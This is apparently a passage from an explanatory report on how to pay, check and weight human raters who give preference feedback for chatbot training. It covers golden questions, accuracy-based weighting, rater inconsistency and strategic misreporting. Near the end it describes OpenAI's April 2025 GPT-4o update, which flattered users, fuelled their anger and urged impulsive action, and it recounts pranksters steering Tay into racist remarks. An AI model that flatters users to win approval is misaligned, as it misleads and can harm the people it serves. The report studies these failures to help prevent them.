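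| | Hired raters | Users who click | Invited panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason to rate | Pay | Self-expression | A promised say, sometimes with a fee |
| Main reason to take care | Checks tied to pay or future work | Almost none | Belief that the answer will count |
| Likely distortion | Giving checkers what they look for | Strong opinions and first impressions dominate | Only some people accept the invitation |

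### Hidden questions and bonuses

A company can mix in questions whose answers it already knows, called golden questions, and pay a bonus to raters who get enough of them right. Unlike peer prediction, this can expose a shortcut that all the raters share. For example, raters who always pick the longer answer will get a golden question wrong whenever the longer answer is wrong.

Suppose the golden questions are as hard as ordinary comparisons, so a careful rater gets 80% right and a skimmer 60%. The bonus goes to anyone who gets at least 70% right.

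| Golden questions | Careful rater passes | Skimmer passes | Smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 5 times the cost of care |
| 10 | 88% | 38% | 2 times |
| 100 | 99% | 2% | 1.03 times |

The cost of care here is the cost of reading the whole batch carefully, and the last column is 1 divided by the difference between the two pass rates. The number of other raters doesn't affect the calculation, so a rater in a pool of a million has the same incentive to read carefully as one in a pool of ten, although the company has to pay every rater.

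The golden questions paper analyses this with a principal-agent model, which economists use when employers can't see how hard their employees work. The company announces a base wage, a bonus and a test. The annotator then chooses how committed to be, weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company estimates this commitment from the annotator's answers to n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

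The paper assumes that annotators dislike risk, so the company has to pay them extra to accept a bonus that depends partly on luck. More checks reduce the role of luck. If annotators didn't mind risk, one golden question would be enough. The bonus would have to be five times the cost of care, but annotators would accept a lower base wage in exchange for the chance of earning it.

However, raters also respond to the number of checks. With 100 golden questions, a rater who eases off from 80% to 75% accuracy still passes about 90% of the time. With 1,000, the same rater passes almost every time and has no reason to work harder. To keep raters at 80%, the company must raise the pass mark close to 80%, and then some careful raters fail through bad luck.

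The paper proves that, for this reason, the company's loss compared with being able to observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to

1 / √(n × ln n)

If annotators' effort were fixed, uncertainty about who passes would fall exponentially with the number of golden questions, n. Ignoring constants, increasing n from 10 to 100 cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.5. A company could instead pay a little for each correct golden answer. The loss then shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, but according to the paper, the company has less control over how much effort each annotator chooses.

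The paper recommends between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, partly because raters can find ways around a scheme with only a few. That number suits contractors who rate all day but wouldn't suit a pool like PRISM, where the median participant made 19 comparisons in total.

### Which questions make good checks

Suppose an annotator reads attentively with probability θ and otherwise tosses a coin. If attentive people choose answer A with probability p, this annotator chooses A with probability

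1/2 + θ × (p − 1/2)

When attentive people split evenly, p is 1/2 and θ drops out, so the company can't learn anything about attention from the rater's choice. At p = 0.6, the company needs at least 25 times as many questions to estimate θ as it would if all attentive people agreed. Golden questions therefore need answers that are almost certain. They also need to look like the other questions, or raters will take care only when they recognise a golden question.

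To find such questions cheaply, the paper uses an existing reward model and selects the pairs on which the model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets tested, the model agreed with the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. The researchers suggest that human experts then filter the selection.

The filtering matters because a reward model that has learned to favour long answers may select golden questions that reward raters for favouring them too. Easy questions also can't show whether a rater takes care with hard ones. A rater could glance at each pair, catch every obvious failure, guess at random on the rest and still collect the bonus.

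The researchers then tested two kinds of check on 90 people from Prolific, a site that recruits participants for online studies. Each person saw nine prompts, two of them golden, and chose the safer of two responses to each. Getting both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions were pairs that the reward model scored as clear. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to select a particular response. One instruction was to select advice on humiliating a former partner online, so it tested whether people had read the instruction rather than whether they could recognise the safer response.

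| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven questions, among those who passed | Among those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Written instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap between annotators who passed and those who failed is 11 points for the clear pairs and 7 points for the instructions. The paper concludes that clear pairs are better at identifying good annotators. But the two gaps differ by only four points, and with so few people and seven questions each, chance alone could produce a difference of about nine points. Because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment doesn't show whether offering one makes people more careful.

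A rater may get a golden question wrong through laziness or dishonesty, and the company may want to treat these differently. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan introduced a model in which annotators choose both how much effort to make and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have: Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility and Effort Competitiveness. As the names suggest, the first is about ruling out equilibria in which raters answer without informing themselves, the second requires, in some form, that honesty be an equilibrium, and the third concerns whether effort is rewarded. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but they only "hope to prove" that it has all three properties.

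### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer can also reward accuracy with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed a rule under which every rater starts with a weight of 1. In each round, raters report how likely they think it is that the first of two answers is better, and the developer takes a weighted average. Once the developer learns which answers were in fact better, it updates each rater's weight:

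new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is a small number that sets how quickly weights change. Squared error encourages honesty because it is a proper scoring rule. A rater who thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being better expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 60% and 0.40 if they report 100%.

Cruder rules can reward exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a report within 20 percentage points of the truth (0% or 100%) earns a weight of 1, one between 20 and 50 points away earns 0.5, and one further away earns nothing. A rater who believes the outcome is 60% likely expects a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 60%, but 0.6 from reporting 80% or more.

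Both papers assume that raters want as much total weight as possible, and their results depend on this assumption. For example, the median is strategyproof when raters want the result to be close to their own opinion. But in the 2024 model, raters want the developer to use their report, so they all give the same number, whatever they believe.

In the 2026 simulations, with five raters and 500 rounds, the most accurate rater ended up with over 90% of the weight. The effective number of raters, as defined in the section on pool sizes, was therefore at most about 1.2. Hao and Duan intended this, since they judge their rule by how close it comes to following the single best rater.

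A rater with 90% of the weight can decide almost anything. Suppose this rater cares about one of the 20 questions in a round, is certain that the first answer is better and reports the opposite with full confidence. Even if everyone else reports the truth, the weighted average favours the wrong answer by 90% to 10%. With the α that Hao and Duan recommend for this case, about 0.054, the rater loses about 0.25% of their weight by lying. Their proof of honesty doesn't cover this lie because it assumes that raters want only weight, whereas people who seek influence usually intend to use it to change results.

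A rater may also want to protect their weight, which encourages honesty only if the developer can learn the truth. A common method in crowdsourcing is to estimate the truth from the raters' own reports and give more weight to raters whose reports are close to the estimate. Hao and Duan prove that raters can gain by reporting dishonestly under this method, since siding with the majority can make them appear more reliable.

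The 2026 paper considers questions that someone can check later, such as whether a road was congested or a radio channel was busy. For traffic, it suggests checking against data from nearly 40,000 sensors under Californian roads. It notes that ordinary crowd work has no such check. Even with a check, the rule learns slowly. Hao and Duan give a weekly update as an example of a round, and at that rate 500 rounds would take almost ten years.

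Neither paper tested the rule on people. The 2024 paper's simulations used randomly generated preferences. In the 2026 paper's test on real data, the "raters" were radio receivers that reported the probability that a channel was in use.

### When raters disagree with themselves

Weights and bonuses both assume that a rater has an opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this assumption on two datasets by looking for people who had judged nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, participants scored chatbot responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

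PRISM reports 136 cases in which someone scored two similar exchanges at least 15 points apart. In many of these, the responses differed, which explains the gap. Only 44 involved exactly the same prompt, response and chatbot. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the content gave people nothing to have a preference about. They attributed another 14 to preferences people made up on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time.

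In PluriHarms, 17% of the ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a more technically worded request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

PluriHarms also found that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this finding uses a different measure. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they compared how much the ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They then repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Annotators whose ratings varied less within themes rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing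 the others made the verdicts stricter.

This measure can penalise careful raters. Someone who scores a request for a company's public address 5 and a request for a stalking victim's home address 95 is drawing a sensible distinction, but the measure counts them as inconsistent because their ratings vary widely within one theme, privacy. The 18.6% figure is also hard to trace. The appendix reports 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half of the annotators counted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but it doesn't explain how these counts relate to the percentage. The result shows that verdicts from five raters depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps, but Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

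Screening people in advance would probably not help. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between annotators. A more promising check is to show raters some of the same items again, at least 20 items later. In one of the paper's examples, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated items work even when an item has no correct answer, whereas golden questions need a known one. But a rater who always picks the longer answer would pass the repeat check, so a developer needs both repeated items and golden questions.

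Shared working conditions might also push raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained stress could change which answers raters prefer, for example toward more comforting ones. Buying more labels would not remove this bias, or any other bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the effect as a hypothesis, offer no new data, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

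### Do raters lie to steer a chatbot?

Carelessness and unstable opinions are easier to document than strategic lies about which answer is better. In most known cases of misreporting, the raters had other motives.

Hao and Duan cite studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, in which many workers lied on screening questions to get better-paid tasks. They claimed to belong to a required group, to have certain experience or to own a certain device. These lies affect the ratings because people who don't qualify end up giving them, but the workers aren't trying to produce any particular result.

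Hao and Duan's other example is the "wet bias" of weather forecasters, who overstate the chance of rain. Hao and Duan interpret this as an attempt to gain influence over a combined forecast, but forecasters might just as well exaggerate to avoid complaints from people caught in unexpected rain.

The clearest case of people deliberately steering a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released in 2016 and which learned from conversations on Twitter. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) recounts that a group of pranksters got it to make racist comments in less than 24 hours. They acted together, had a large and quick effect, and could see the results, whereas a hired rater usually works alone and never learns what a rating changed.

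None of these cases shows a hired rater choosing the worse answer to change a chatbot. That is weak evidence of honesty, because such a lie looks the same as an unusual preference. A developer could catch it only with golden questions on the subject the rater wants to influence. Raters who know little about the other raters have less reason to lie, as do voters under the Borda count, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) compares relying on this ignorance to relying on secrecy for computer security. Raters can learn more by talking to each other or reading the methods that developers publish.

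### Honest clicks that misled a chatbot

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

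OpenAI attributed part of the problem to users' clicks. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes its explanation that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but that the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. Outsiders can't test how much of the problem came from the clicks.

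This can happen without any user lying, because someone who enjoys a flattering answer and presses thumbs-up is truthfully reporting how it felt. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering answer to a candid one when they first read it. The fitted score gap is then 0.41, and a chatbot that starts out giving both answers equally often will flatter 98% of the time after training with τ = 0.1. Collecting more clicks or using a strategyproof rule would not help, because users are already reporting their preferences honestly.

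The damage depends on how much weight the developer gives the clicks. If the primary reward signal favours the candid answer by 0.3, the developer can add the clicks at half weight and the candid answer still scores higher, by about 0.1. At full weight, the flattering answer scores higher by about 0.1. Each signal may look reasonable on its own, so a developer has to test the combination.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company told its testers to focus on tone and style and didn't explicitly ask them to look for sycophancy. Some testers said the model seemed slightly "off". However, a sample of users who tried the update rated it well, which persuaded OpenAI to release it. Those users were judging individual answers, much as they do when they click to rate one. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback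 and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. To measure that, it would need to ask people about an answer after they had lived with the advice for a while.
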